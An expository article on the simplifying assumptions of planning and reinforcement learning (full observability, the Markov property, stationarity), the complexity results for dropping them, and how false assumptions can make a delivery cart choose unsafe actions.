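# Simplifying assumptions in planning and reinforcement learning, and their safety costs

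## Decision problems and the three assumptions that make them solvable

Planning and reinforcement learning are branches of artificial intelligence that study how to choose actions over time, when each choice changes the situation for the next. A planning program computes a course of action from a model, which describes what each action is likely to do. A reinforcement learning program usually starts without a model. It tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and adjusts its behaviour to raise the score. Engineers apply both to robots, games, communication networks and, more recently, the training of language models.

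Planning and reinforcement learning share a mathematical framework, the Markov decision process (MDP), which Richard Bellman introduced in 1957. A computer can solve an MDP because the framework makes three simplifying assumptions: the agent sees everything relevant, the present situation contains all the information that matters about the future, and the rules of the world stay fixed. All three fail on streets and in hospitals. A system that relies on these assumptions can choose a harmful action because it calculates that the action is the best available.

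### States, actions and rewards

Suppose a small self-driving delivery cart is approaching a crossing. A van is parked beside the crossing, and there may be a person behind it.

The cart is the *agent*, a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action. Its *actions* are to drive on, creep forward or stop. The *state* is the full description of the current situation, on which the next situation depends: the cart's position and speed, the position of the van, whether someone is behind it, and which way that person is walking. After each action the agent receives a *reward*, a number that scores the immediate result. The cart's designers choose these numbers, and might set a large positive reward for a delivery, a small penalty for every second of delay and an enormous penalty for hitting someone. Bista (2026) warns in *Reinforcement Learning* that a badly chosen reward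 can produce behaviour that is optimal for the formula but undesirable in the real system.

A *policy* is a rule that maps what the agent knows to an action, such as "creep whenever a vehicle blocks the view, otherwise drive on". The *value* of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward if it follows a given policy. Most formulations shrink later rewards by a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, so that the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. Discounting keeps the sum finite when the task has no natural end. It amounts to assuming that the task ends with probability 1 − γ at every step.

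The choice of γ matters for safety. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calculates that for an agent that acts ten times a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to a lifetime of about two seconds. At that setting, a collision five seconds ahead would count for only about 8 per cent of its stated penalty in the cart's current choice.

### The Bellman equation

The obvious way to find the best policy is to list every policy and compare them. This fails almost at once. With only 20 states and three actions there are 3²⁰ policies, about 3.5 billion. Bellman's method avoids the list by relating the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it:

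> V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) ]

Here V(s) is the value of state s under the best policy, R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for taking action a in s, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that a leads from s to s′. The sum runs over all possible next states s′. The value of a state is the reward for the best next action plus the discounted average value of the states that action may lead to, so the equation reduces a problem about the whole future to a problem about one step.

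The equation also yields a procedure called *value iteration*. The program starts with a table of zeros, one per state. It recomputes each entry from the right-hand side, using the old table for V(s′), then repeats this with the new table. For the cart, the first pass gives a terrible value only to states in which the cart is too close and too fast to avoid a collision. The next pass lowers the values of states from which every action risks leading there. Further passes lower the values of states farther back along the road, until the table shows where the cart should start braking.

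*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) gives a numerical example. An office robot earns a reward of 3 for each step on which nobody is waiting for coffee and 1 for each step on which no mail is waiting. Delivering mail always works, while delivering coffee works 30 per cent of the time. If the robot holds both and has one action left, it should deliver the mail, because that earns a certain 1, while delivering the coffee earns an expected 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. If it starts empty-handed with three actions left, it should fetch the coffee, because it has time to try again if the first delivery fails. The expected total is 2.43 for the coffee and 2.0 for the mail. The program calculates the three-action values from the two-action table, which it built from the one-action table, so it never has to consider a whole plan.

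Each pass takes roughly as many multiplications as the number of states squared times the number of actions, or 1,200 for 20 states and three actions. The number of passes grows as γ approaches 1 and the agent looks further ahead. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives a bound on the error when the program stops: if no entry changed by more than ε in the last pass, acting on the table loses at most 2εγ/(1 − γ) compared with the best possible policy.

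That guarantee holds within the model, and the equation relies on three simplifications. The agent chooses its action based on s, so it must know s. The probability T depends only on s and a, so given these, earlier states and actions have no further effect on the transition. T and R also do not change over time.

### Full observability, the Markov property and stationarity

*Full observability* is the assumption that the agent's *observation*, which is whatever its sensors or inputs report, reveals the whole state. For the cart, this would mean that the camera always shows whether someone is behind the van. A fully observable office robot is just as implausible, since it would observe whether mail has arrived even when it is in another room.

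The *Markov property* holds when, given the present state and action, the past adds nothing to the prediction of what comes next:

> Pr(next state | present state, action, entire past) = Pr(next state | present state, action)

If the state includes everybody's position, speed and direction, it makes no difference to the cart how they came to be there.

*Stationarity* is the assumption that the rules for transitions and rewards do not change over time. If the cart's model is stationary, it uses the same chance of a person stepping out at ten in the morning and three in the afternoon, and the same braking distance in January and June.

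A problem can violate one of these assumptions while satisfying the others, but in practice they tend to fail together, because a single hidden variable can look like a violation of any of them. Bista gives the standard small example of a robot that sees one camera image at a time. Two identical images can come from different velocities, so the same image followed by the same action can lead to different results. The sequence of images is therefore not Markov, even though the physics is, and the previous image would improve the prediction.

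Now suppose there is a school near the crossing and the cart has no information about its hours. The state is partly hidden, because it includes whether school is out and no sensor reports that. The cart's observations also stop being Markov, because three children in the last minute make a fourth more likely. An engineer who plots crossings by the hour will conclude that the world changed at three o'clock. All three effects arise because the cart doesn't know whether school is out. In a related case, a hidden setting stays fixed within each run but differs between runs. Murphy treats this as a special kind of partially observed problem. A cart faces this kind of problem when it moves to a new neighbourhood with its own unseen road-crossing habits.

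The Markov property and stationarity are therefore properties of a description, not of the world itself. Boutilier and colleagues say this explicitly, and note that a modeller can restore the Markov property by including more information in the state whenever the dynamics depend on a limited stretch of the past. Adding velocity or the time of day, for example, solves the problem in theory.

However, every yes-or-no fact added to the state doubles the number of states, so thirty such facts give more than a billion. Enlarging the state also does not provide the data needed to predict what happens in the new states. Even if a cart's state includes the time of day, data from morning runs will not show how people behave at three in the afternoon.

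Some other assumptions usually travel with these:

- The agent can undo its mistakes. In training, an episode that ends badly simply restarts from a fresh initial state, whereas a cart that has hit someone cannot restart.
- The agent acts alone. A single-agent MDP folds other people's behaviour into the transition probabilities, as if pedestrians were weather, although a pedestrian who sees the cart slow down may step out because of it.
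- Rewards add up step by step. A requirement such as "never block the crossing for more than ten seconds" does not fit that form unless the state also records how long the cart has been standing there.

### Acting on a belief

A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) drops full observability and keeps the other assumptions. It adds to the MDP a set of possible observations and a function O(s′, a, o), which gives the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′. The state still has the Markov property, but the agent cannot see it directly.

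One shortcut is to treat the latest observation as the state, which gives a *memoryless policy*. Under such a policy, the cart would do the same thing at every crossing that looks the same. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman point out in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* that even the best memoryless policy can perform arbitrarily badly, because states that look identical may require different actions.

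The principled alternative is a *belief*, the probability the agent assigns to each possible hidden state, given its history. After taking action a and observing o, the agent computes its new belief b′ from the old belief b by Bayes' rule:

> b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum over all previous states s gives the predicted probability of each current state before the agent takes its new observation into account. The factor O corrects this prediction according to how likely the observation is in each state. The division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

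Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the belief update with a corridor of four squares, the third of which is the goal. The agent can observe only whether it is on the goal square. A move works 90 per cent of the time and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. The agent starts with equal belief in each of the other three squares and moves east. Before it observes anything, its predicted probabilities for the four squares are 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300. It then does not see the goal, which rules out the third square, and dividing the other probabilities by their sum of 0.667 gives 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, its belief in the right-most square is 0.74, up from 0.33 at the start.

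The cart learns much less from seeing nobody. An empty picture is strong evidence of an empty crossing only if the camera would have shown anyone who was there. When a van blocks the view, the camera would show nobody whether or not someone is behind the van, so the factor O is nearly the same in both cases and the cart's belief hardly changes. A cart that assumes full observability treats the same picture as proof that the crossing is clear.

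If an agent computes its belief correctly, no further detail about the past would improve its knowledge of the present state. The sequence of beliefs is therefore Markov, so a POMDP becomes an MDP whose states are beliefs, and the Bellman equation applies again. But there are infinitely many beliefs, so the table in value iteration would need infinitely many rows.

Planning over beliefs also gives the agent a reason to gather information before it acts. Cassandra and colleagues use a puzzle with two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a fortune. Listening carries a small penalty and points to the correct door 85 per cent of the time. The optimal policy listens until the reports for one side outnumber those for the other by two, then opens a door. The cart also gathers information when it creeps forward to see past the van. Cassandra and colleagues also describe a method that needs less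 computation, which accounts for the agent's present uncertainty but assumes it will vanish after the next step. The resulting policies never act just to gain information, because the method assumes the agent will soon have it anyway.

### What "hard" means

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, and a problem with such an algorithm is *tractable*. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) puts planning in an MDP at about K⁴ steps when the numbers of states, actions and time steps are all at most K. For K = 1,000 that is 10¹² steps, which takes about 17 minutes on a machine that does a billion steps a second. An exponential algorithm with 2ᴷ steps would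 need about 10³⁰¹ steps.

*Quasipolynomial* time lies between polynomial and exponential time. The exponent grows slowly with K, as in K raised to the power log K. At K = 1,000, this is about 10³⁰ steps, which is far fewer than the exponential figure but would still take the same machine tens of trillions of years. Dobson and colleagues prove a quasipolynomial bound for approximate planning in POMDPs whose observations allow a correct guess of the state with at least some fixed probability.

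A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Finding the best memoryless policy for a POMDP is NP-hard, and nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem. A problem is *PSPACE-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Exact POMDP planning over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-hard. Intuitively, this is because a plan must specify an action for every possible sequence of observations. A problem is *undecidable* if no algorithm can give the right answer to every instance in finite time. POMDP planning with no limit on the number of steps is undecidable, and a program may search through ever longer plans without determining whether a good enough one exists.

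All these labels describe worst cases, meaning how badly an algorithm can do on what Boutilier and colleagues call an "arbitrarily unfortunate" instance. Dobson and colleagues note that people often solve NP-hard problems efficiently because real problems have structure. Problems with polynomial-time algorithms can also be hard in practice. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (2013) notes that the algorithms guaranteed to solve MDPs in polynomial time are impractical for most MDPs.

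### Three questions to ask of a failure

Three claims need separate evidence, because each can be false: that exact planning is intractable, that designers therefore make simplifying assumptions, and that those assumptions lead to people getting hurt.

The hardness theorems concern whole classes of problems, and a particular crossing may be simple to solve exactly. With one van and one possible pedestrian who stays put, the uncertainty is a single number, the probability that someone is there. Cassandra and colleagues solved a problem with 23 states, 4 actions and 11 observations in under half an hour on 1990s computers. A busy street with dozens of half-hidden people is much harder to solve.

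Designers may not have made the assumption to reduce computation. Murphy introduces the Markov assumption "to simplify things" and full observability to simplify them even more, which could refer to computation or just to a cleaner textbook. Designers may also have lacked a model of the hidden part, since a belief update needs the functions T and O, which somebody has to estimate from data. Or they may have saved money on a sensor, or never thought about the van. Their stated reasons, or a record of an exact method that proved too slow, would help show why they made the assumption.

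To test whether a false assumption caused a failure, we can change the assumption and keep everything else the same. If a cart with the same brakes, the same reward and a proper belief about the space behind the van would have slowed down, the assumption caused the accident. If the cart would have hit the person anyway, because the penalty for delay was too high or the brakes were worn, the assumption was false but did not cause the accident.

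## How much harder planning becomes when an assumption is dropped

Planning under all three assumptions is easy by the standards of complexity theory. With S states, A actions and H time steps, value iteration takes about H × S × A × S operations, which is the source of Dobson and colleagues' K⁴ figure.

The difficulty is that the size of S doubles with every yes-or-no variable in the description of the world. With thirty variables, if every state can lead to every other, one action at one time step needs about 10¹⁸ multiplications, which would take about 36 years at a billion a second. If each action has only ten possible results, the same step takes eleven seconds. With sixty variables, it takes about 365 years even with only ten results per action.

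*The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, by Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, analyzes planning problems described compactly by variables instead of by a full list of states. Deciding whether a good enough plan exists is then EXP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve in exponential time. If the plan may take only a polynomial number of actions, the problem is PSPACE-complete. EXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so planning can be intractable even in a fully observed, unchanging world. Most theorems about hidden states measure difficulty more generously, against an input that lists every state, so the hardness they prove is in addition to the growth in the number of states, S.

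### Hiding the state

Without full observability, the best action can depend on everything the agent has done and seen. With 4 actions and 10 observations, each step multiplies the number of possible histories by 40, so ten steps produce about 10¹⁶ of them. Researchers call this growth the *curse of history*.

Planning over beliefs instead of histories leads to the *curse of dimensionality*. A program can round each belief to the nearest point on a grid, but a standard grid that keeps the total rounding error below 0.1 has about 2 × 10¹⁵ points for 10 states and 4 × 10³² for 20.

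A cleverer algorithm might avoid both curses, so neither proves that planning is hard. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that finding the best policy over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-hard. Dobson and colleagues point out that hiding part of the state is enough to make the problem this hard, even when the rules never change and the sensors have no random noise.

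A *reduction* proves hardness by turning a problem already known to be hard into a planning problem. Here the hard problem is *satisfiability*, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that every clause is true. In the planning version, the environment picks one clause at random and never reveals it to the agent. The agent sets the variables one at a time and earns a reward of 1 if its settings make that clause true.

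If some assignment satisfies the formula, the agent can play that assignment and always earn 1. Otherwise every assignment breaks at least one of the m clauses, and the agent's expected reward is at most 1 − 1/m. For example, with the four clauses "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y", any choice of x and y breaks exactly one, so the agent can expect at most 0.75. A program that could always compute the best expected reward could therefore decide satisfiability, which is NP-hard.

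The game needs only about 2mn states for n variables and m clauses, because the state records just the hidden clause, the step number and whether the agent has satisfied the clause yet. If the agent could see the clause, the problem would be trivial, since setting one variable correctly would be enough. The problem becomes PSPACE-hard when every second variable is set at random and the agent sees each result. The agent then needs a strategy that works for every possible sequence of random settings.

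Planning under partial observability remains hard even when the policy uses no memory. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) cites Michael Littman's 1994 proof that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard. Treating each observation as the full state gives an MDP that is easy to solve, but its solution may not be the best memoryless policy for the real problem.

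Accepting a slightly worse plan doesn't help in general either. Suppose the agent plays the clause game twenty times, with a new hidden clause each time, and earns the reward only if it wins every round. With the four-clause formula, the agent's best chance of success is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 per cent, while with a satisfiable formula it is still 100 per cent. The gap is so large that even a very rough approximation of the best chance would show which kind of formula the agent faces.

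Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, prove limits on how well efficient algorithms can approximate the best policy, for several types of policy. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee finding a memoryless policy whose value is within a fixed fraction of the best one's. The same holds for policies that use the full history, unless P = PSPACE. They conclude that designers can get plans "efficiently or with quality guarantees, but rarely both".

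A good policy can also be too large to store. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that, under a standard complexity assumption, some optimal policies have no description of polynomial size. Golowich and colleagues extend this to approximately optimal policies, which may not fit even in quasipolynomial space. A cart might therefore lack the memory to hold a good policy, however much computing its makers had done in advance.

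Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that when a task has no final step, no algorithm can always decide whether some policy reaches a given value. This is true even with a discount factor, but discounting makes approximation possible. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95 and rewards of at most 1 per step, everything after step 200 adds less than 0.001 to the total, so a program can ignore it. Without discounting, later rewards never become negligible, and Lusena and colleagues list even approximate planning as uncomputable in one such case.

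### Several agents with separate views

Planning is harder still for two delivery carts that approach the same crossing with separate cameras and no radio link. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002), Daniel Bernstein, Robert Givan, Neil Immerman and Shlomo Zilberstein proved that planning over a limited number of steps is NEXP-complete even for two agents that share one reward but see different observations. NEXP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Its hardest problems are proven to have no polynomial-time algorithm, whereas nobody has ruled one out for PSPACE.

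A single agent can summarize its history as a belief and choose the best action for each belief separately. Each of the two carts must also predict what the other will do, which depends on what the other has seen. They have no shared belief to plan from, so a planner has to choose both complete policies together. With two possible observations and ten decisions, each cart can face 1,023 histories. If it can choose between two actions after each history, it has 2¹⁰²³ possible policies.

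### Observability

In the clause game the agent never gets useful information about the hidden clause. Golowich and colleagues asked what happens if every observation is at least somewhat informative. Their condition, *γ-observability*, compares any two beliefs b and b′ about the state:

> ‖predicted observations under b − predicted observations under b′‖ ≥ γ ‖b − b′‖

The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities, and γ here measures sensor quality and is unrelated to the discount factor. Under the condition, beliefs that differ a lot must predict noticeably different observations. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has γ = 1/2. The condition does not restrict how the world changes. Designers often cannot control that, but they can add or improve sensors.

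Under this condition an agent can forget its distant past. Suppose a pedestrian is standing at the crossing, and a sensor that is right 75 per cent of the time reports whether anyone is there. One cart starts with a belief of 50 per cent that someone is present, and another starts with 10 per cent. Each "present" report triples the odds that someone is there, and each "absent" report cuts them to a third. Once there have been four more "present" reports than "absent" ones, the two beliefs are 98.8 and 90 per cent. After eight more "present" than "absent" reports, they are 99.98 and 99.86 per cent, so the initial belief hardly matters.

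Golowich and colleagues prove that the gap between a mistaken belief and the correct one shrinks on average in every γ-observable problem. Observability makes different beliefs predict different observations, so what the agent sees tends to correct the mistaken one. A single misleading observation can still widen the gap, so the proof tracks its expected size over many steps.

Their algorithm takes advantage of this by keeping only a short window of recent actions and observations. For each possible window, it starts from equal belief in every state, updates that belief through the window and runs value iteration on the result. To come within ε of the best total reward, the algorithm needs at most

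> H × (O × A)^(C log(SH/ε) / γ⁴)

steps, where O is the number of observations and C is a constant. The exponent grows only with the logarithm of the problem size, so the running time is quasipolynomial when γ is fixed.

The constants in the bound make it very weak. In the detailed proof, the gap is guaranteed to shrink by a factor of 1 − γ⁴/2⁴⁰ per step, so for γ = 1/2 it is certain to halve only after about 12 trillion steps. Beliefs can converge far faster, as the pedestrian example shows, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

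The cart behind the van does not meet the condition, because the camera shows the same picture whether or not someone is hidden. Opposite beliefs therefore lead to the same predicted observation, and γ = 0. Observability also requires at least as many possible observations as states.

### Decodability

Dobson and colleagues replace observability with a weaker condition. A *decoder* is a rule, possibly randomized, for guessing the state from one observation. A problem is *ρ-decodable* if some decoder is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the true state is.

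The van problem is decodable even though it is not observable. Two states, "someone" and "nobody", produce the same picture, so guessing between them with a coin flip gives ρ = 1/2. With ten hiding places that may each hold a person, 1,024 states produce the same picture and ρ falls to 1/1,024. Dobson and colleagues prove that every γ-observable problem is at least γ²/9-decodable. They also show that finding the best decoder takes polynomial time, whereas computing the best γ for a given sensor is NP-hard.

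If the agent knew that a particular guess was right, it could compute its belief from that point and ignore everything earlier. The agent never knows this, but a long enough window almost certainly contains a correct guess. The algorithm stores the recent window and a probability for each possible time of the last correct guess. These probabilities preserve whatever still matters from the older history. The algorithm does not need the agent to forget quickly, unlike the method of Golowich and colleagues. Dobson and colleagues construct a decodable problem in which forgetting takes a number of steps proportional to the number of states.

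The running time is a polynomial in the input size multiplied by

> (C₁ × A × O × S × H / ε)^(C₂ log(C₃H/ε) / ρ)

where the C's are constants. The number of possible windows accounts for much of this. Suppose each look identifies the state with probability 0.5. Seven looks then give a 1 − 0.5⁷ = 99.2 per cent chance that at least one was right. With 4 actions, 10 observations and 10 states to guess from, each step can turn out in 400 ways, so seven steps have 400⁷ possible windows, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁸.

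That calculation is more optimistic than the theorem. The proof relies on a correct guess with probability only ρ/2 per step, so reaching the same 99 per cent takes seventeen looks instead of seven. The proof must also keep the error small over the whole task. For a task of 100 steps with rewards of at most 1 per step and a permitted total error of 1, the formula sets the window at 43 steps, which gives about 10¹¹² possible windows. That is far fewer than the roughly 10¹⁶⁰ possible full histories, but still too many for the program to be usable.

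Golowich and colleagues also argued that no algorithm could do much better. They used the clause game with a sensor that reveals the whole state with probability γ and otherwise reports a random one. Each action sets many variables at once, so the agent gets few sensor readings per round. In some rounds it learns nothing about the clause, and with enough repetition those rounds add up to a large loss if the formula is unsatisfiable. For fixed γ, a formula with n variables becomes a planning problem of size K, where log K is proportional to √n. A planner that ran in K^(o(log K)) steps, where the exponent grows more slowly than log K, would then solve the formula in 2^(o(n)) steps, where the exponent grows more slowly than n.

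The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH) states that no subexponential-time algorithm exists for 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability with at most three variables per clause. If ETH is true, the bound holds for observable problems, and it also applies to decodable problems because every observable problem is decodable.

### Changing the rules

A change the designer knows about in advance makes planning only slightly harder. If a pedestrian is more likely to step out at three o'clock, value iteration can use a different transition table for that time. The algorithms for observable and decodable problems also allow the rules to differ from step to step.

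Unforeseen changes are harder to handle. *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning* (Papadimitriou and Peng, 2023) examines how much computation it takes to update a solution after a small change to a fully observed MDP. In the smallest change it considers, one action in one state becomes slightly more likely to lead to one result and less likely to lead to another. A program must track the best achievable value through a long series of such changes.

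"The Complexity of Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning" proves that updating the solution to an MDP with S states, A actions and H steps takes almost S × A × H operations per change, on average over a worst-case series of changes, unless the *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* (SETH) is false. SETH, a stronger form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), states that exhaustive search is close to the best possible method for satisfiability with long clauses. An MDP with 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps has a million combinations of state, action and step. If each action has only a few possible results, solving that MDP from scratch takes a few million operations, so updating the old solution instead would save almost nothing. The bound applies even to a program that only needs to distinguish a best value of at least H/4 from one of at most H/100.

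The proof starts from a matching problem with two collections of n sets each, the Bs and the Cs. A program must decide whether some C fits inside some B or whether all the overlaps are tiny. Under SETH, no algorithm can do this much faster than comparing all n² pairs. In the corresponding MDP, the agent chooses a B, chance draws an element from it, and the agent earns a reward if that element also belongs to the current C. The best achievable value therefore shows whether any B overlaps heavily with that C. A few small changes to the transitions replace one C with the next. If a program could process each change quickly, it could go through all the Cs and solve the matching problem faster than SETH allows.

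Adding a new action is easier. It can never lower a state's best achievable value, which is at most H. Papadimitriou and Peng's algorithm passes an increase on to earlier states only when it exceeds ε/4H, which limits how often any value can change. Adding an action takes about H⁵/ε³ operations on average, ignoring logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of states. For 100 steps and ε = 1, however, this is 10¹⁰ operations, far more than solving the example MDP again, so the method saves computation only when the number of states is vast.

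New manoeuvres in a cart's software add to the actions it can take, while ice on the road changes the results of existing actions in many states at once.

### The conjectures that fell in 2026

Voss (2026) reports in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* that OpenAI and Anthropic announced on 26 October 2026 that their AI models had refuted ETH. According to *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026), the refutation implies subexponential algorithms for every problem in a class called SNP. SNP includes satisfiability with any fixed clause length, so SETH is also false.

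The hardness results for planning depend on different assumptions, and most of them survive:

| Planning problem | Result | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Fully observed, described by variables | EXP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm | None |
| Several agents with separate observations | NEXP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm | None |
| Hidden state, no final step | Undecidable | None |
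| Hidden state, limited steps | No polynomial-time algorithm | P ≠ PSPACE |
| Best memoryless policy | No polynomial-time algorithm | P ≠ NP |
| Hidden state, observable or decodable | No algorithm faster than about K^(log K) | ETH, now false |
| Repairing a solution after a change | Almost S × A × H operations per change | SETH, now false |

The bound for observable problems can be replaced by a similar one based on the Satisfiability Hypothesis, an older conjecture that remains a possible premise. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) describes this hypothesis, which states that no deterministic algorithm solves satisfiability in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε between 0 and 1, where L is the length of the formula in bits. A polynomial-time planner would break the hypothesis because, in the construction of Golowich and colleagues, it would solve 3-SAT in about 2^(√n) steps.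 Under the hypothesis, the same calculation rules out any deterministic planner that runs in K^((log K)^(1−δ)) steps for a fixed δ above 0, so quasipolynomial time would still be close to the best possible.

How much computation it takes to repair a changed MDP is now an open question. Papadimitriou and Peng's reduction is still valid, so a fast repair method would give a fast algorithm for the matching problem. SETH was the reason to believe that no such algorithm existed. Its failure does not prove that one exists, because the argument showed only that matching is hard if SETH is true. Other conjectures about quadratic running times have also failed recently. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) notes that Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams solved 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, in about n^1.9992 steps. Researchers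 had conjectured that it needed almost n².

None of this makes a planner faster today. Voss reports that Anthropic's algorithm is faster than brute force only for formulas with more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables. A faster satisfiability algorithm doesn't automatically yield a faster planner either, since the reductions turn formulas into planning problems, not the other way round.

### Worst cases and ordinary streets

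All these theorems concern worst cases built from logical formulas, which planning problems on real streets need not resemble. Lusena and colleagues accept this limitation and say that existing fast algorithms will find nearly optimal policies for many POMDPs. Papadimitriou and Peng write that in deep learning a worst-case result is "never the last word", but they regard theirs as a warning because practitioners had already found changing environments difficult.

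Many real problems are probably easier than the clause game. Nothing the agent does in that game reveals the clause, whereas a cart can creep forward and look behind the van. Some hidden facts also add very little work. Golowich and colleagues discuss problems in which the agent faces one of two MDPs that differ only in their rewards and never learns which. The agent's belief is then a single probability, so ordinary grid methods work well. Lusena and colleagues mention a well-known maze in which one bit of memory is enough for an optimal policy.

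On a busy street, many hidden people can interact with each other and with the cart, so the easy cases no longer apply. Good average performance does not show which situations a fast planner handles badly. If the planner fails in one crossing in a million, a thousand test crossings will probably not include a failure. Under the assumptions in the table, the theorems rule out a general guarantee from a fast planner, but they do not show that the failures happen on real streets or hurt anyone.

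### Did hardness drive the choice?

Some designers have simplified their models to reduce computation. Boutilier and colleagues write that adding detail to the state can improve predictions but also increases the computation needed to make decisions. They describe analysts who build small models by hand and leave out features they consider irrelevant. In AI planning, by contrast, they say that doubts about whether MDPs could handle problems of reasonable size held back the adoption of MDPs. Those doubts were about fully observed models, before anyone added hidden states.

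The hardness theorems do not fully explain why a designer would ignore the hidden state altogether. They rule out fast algorithms with general guarantees, but a designer who gives up the guarantee can still plan approximately using beliefs about the hidden state.

One possible reason is missing data, since even with unlimited computing power, a cart maker would not know how often people step out from behind vans. Theorists who study learning in POMDPs often separate the lack of data from the difficulty of computing a plan. According to Golowich and colleagues, they commonly assume an "oracle" that solves the planning problem, ignore the computation this would take, and ask how much experience the agent needs.

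Even a tractable problem can take too long to solve when decisions have a deadline. A cart that decides ten times a second on a machine that performs a billion operations a second has 10⁸ operations per decision. If solving an MDP takes K⁴ operations, the cart can solve one from scratch in that time only up to K = 100. An intractable problem can still be manageable if engineers compute a policy in advance. A fully observed model is also sometimes easier to write, test and explain.

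These motives lead to different predictions. If computation is the obstacle, we would expect designers to add hidden variables as hardware improves, and to include them already where the belief is only one or two numbers. If data are the obstacle, faster computers will change little, but a new set of recorded crossings should lead designers to change the model. PSPACE-hardness does not explain why a team would ignore a single parked van when it has both the data and the time to track one probability.

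## How a false assumption leads to a wrong action

### Three mistakes at one crossing

Suppose a person is at the cart's crossing on 10 per cent of its approaches. When a person is there, the camera misses them 30 per cent of the time, and it never reports a person who is not there. Over 1,000 approaches, the camera shows an empty crossing 930 times: 900 when nobody is there and 30 when it misses someone. When the camera shows an empty crossing, the probability that a person is there is therefore 30/930, or 3.2 per cent. A cart that assumes full observability treats that probability as zero.

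A more careful cart takes two pictures. If the camera's errors are independent, it misses the same person twice in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent of cases, and the risk falls to 9/909, or 1.0 per cent. But if a parked van caused the first miss, it will cause the second as well. The camera then misses the same 30 people both times, so the second picture adds no information and the risk is still 3.2 per cent. The false assumption is the Markov property. The cart's description of the state includes the person but leaves out the van, so an earlier miss still helps to predict the next one.

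Now suppose the errors really are independent, but a school has opened nearby and a person is at the crossing on 30 per cent of approaches. In 1,000 approaches, two looks miss 27 of the 300 people, and nobody is there on the other 700. When both looks find nobody, the true risk is 27/727, or 3.7 per cent. A cart that assumes stationarity still uses the old 10 per cent and calculates the risk as 1.0 per cent.

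| What the cart assumes | What is true | Clear looks | Believed risk | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The picture shows the whole state | The camera misses 30% of people | 1 | 0% | 3.2% |
| Errors are independent | One obstruction caused both misses | 2 | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| A person is there 10% of the time | A person is there 30% of the time | 2 | 1.0% | 3.7% |

Whether a false belief leads to a wrong action depends on the penalties for each action. Suppose creeping forward carries a penalty of 2 units for delay and prevents any collision, while driving on carries a penalty of 100 units if someone is there and none otherwise. The cart should then creep whenever the risk that someone is there is above 2 per cent. In all three rows, it drives on when it should creep. If the collision penalty were 30 units, the threshold would be 6.7 per cent, and the cart would choose the same action with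 any of the three false beliefs as with the correct one.

Raising the penalty corrects the action for two of the three mistakes. With a penalty of 10,000 units, the threshold is 0.02 per cent, so a cart that estimates the risk at 1.0 per cent will creep. The cart that assumes full observability still drives on, because it estimates the risk at zero, so its expected penalty stays zero.

### How small errors compound

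The crossing was a single decision. In a longer task, a wrong prediction at one step also changes the situation in which the next step begins. The *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, bounds the total effect. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give its standard form for rewards between 0 and 1:

> |V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

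V(s) is the true value of following some policy from state s, and V̂(s) is the same policy's value computed from the wrong model. ε_R is the model's largest error in predicting a reward. ε_T is its largest error in predicting the next state, measured by *L1 distance*, the sum of the absolute differences between the true and predicted probabilities.

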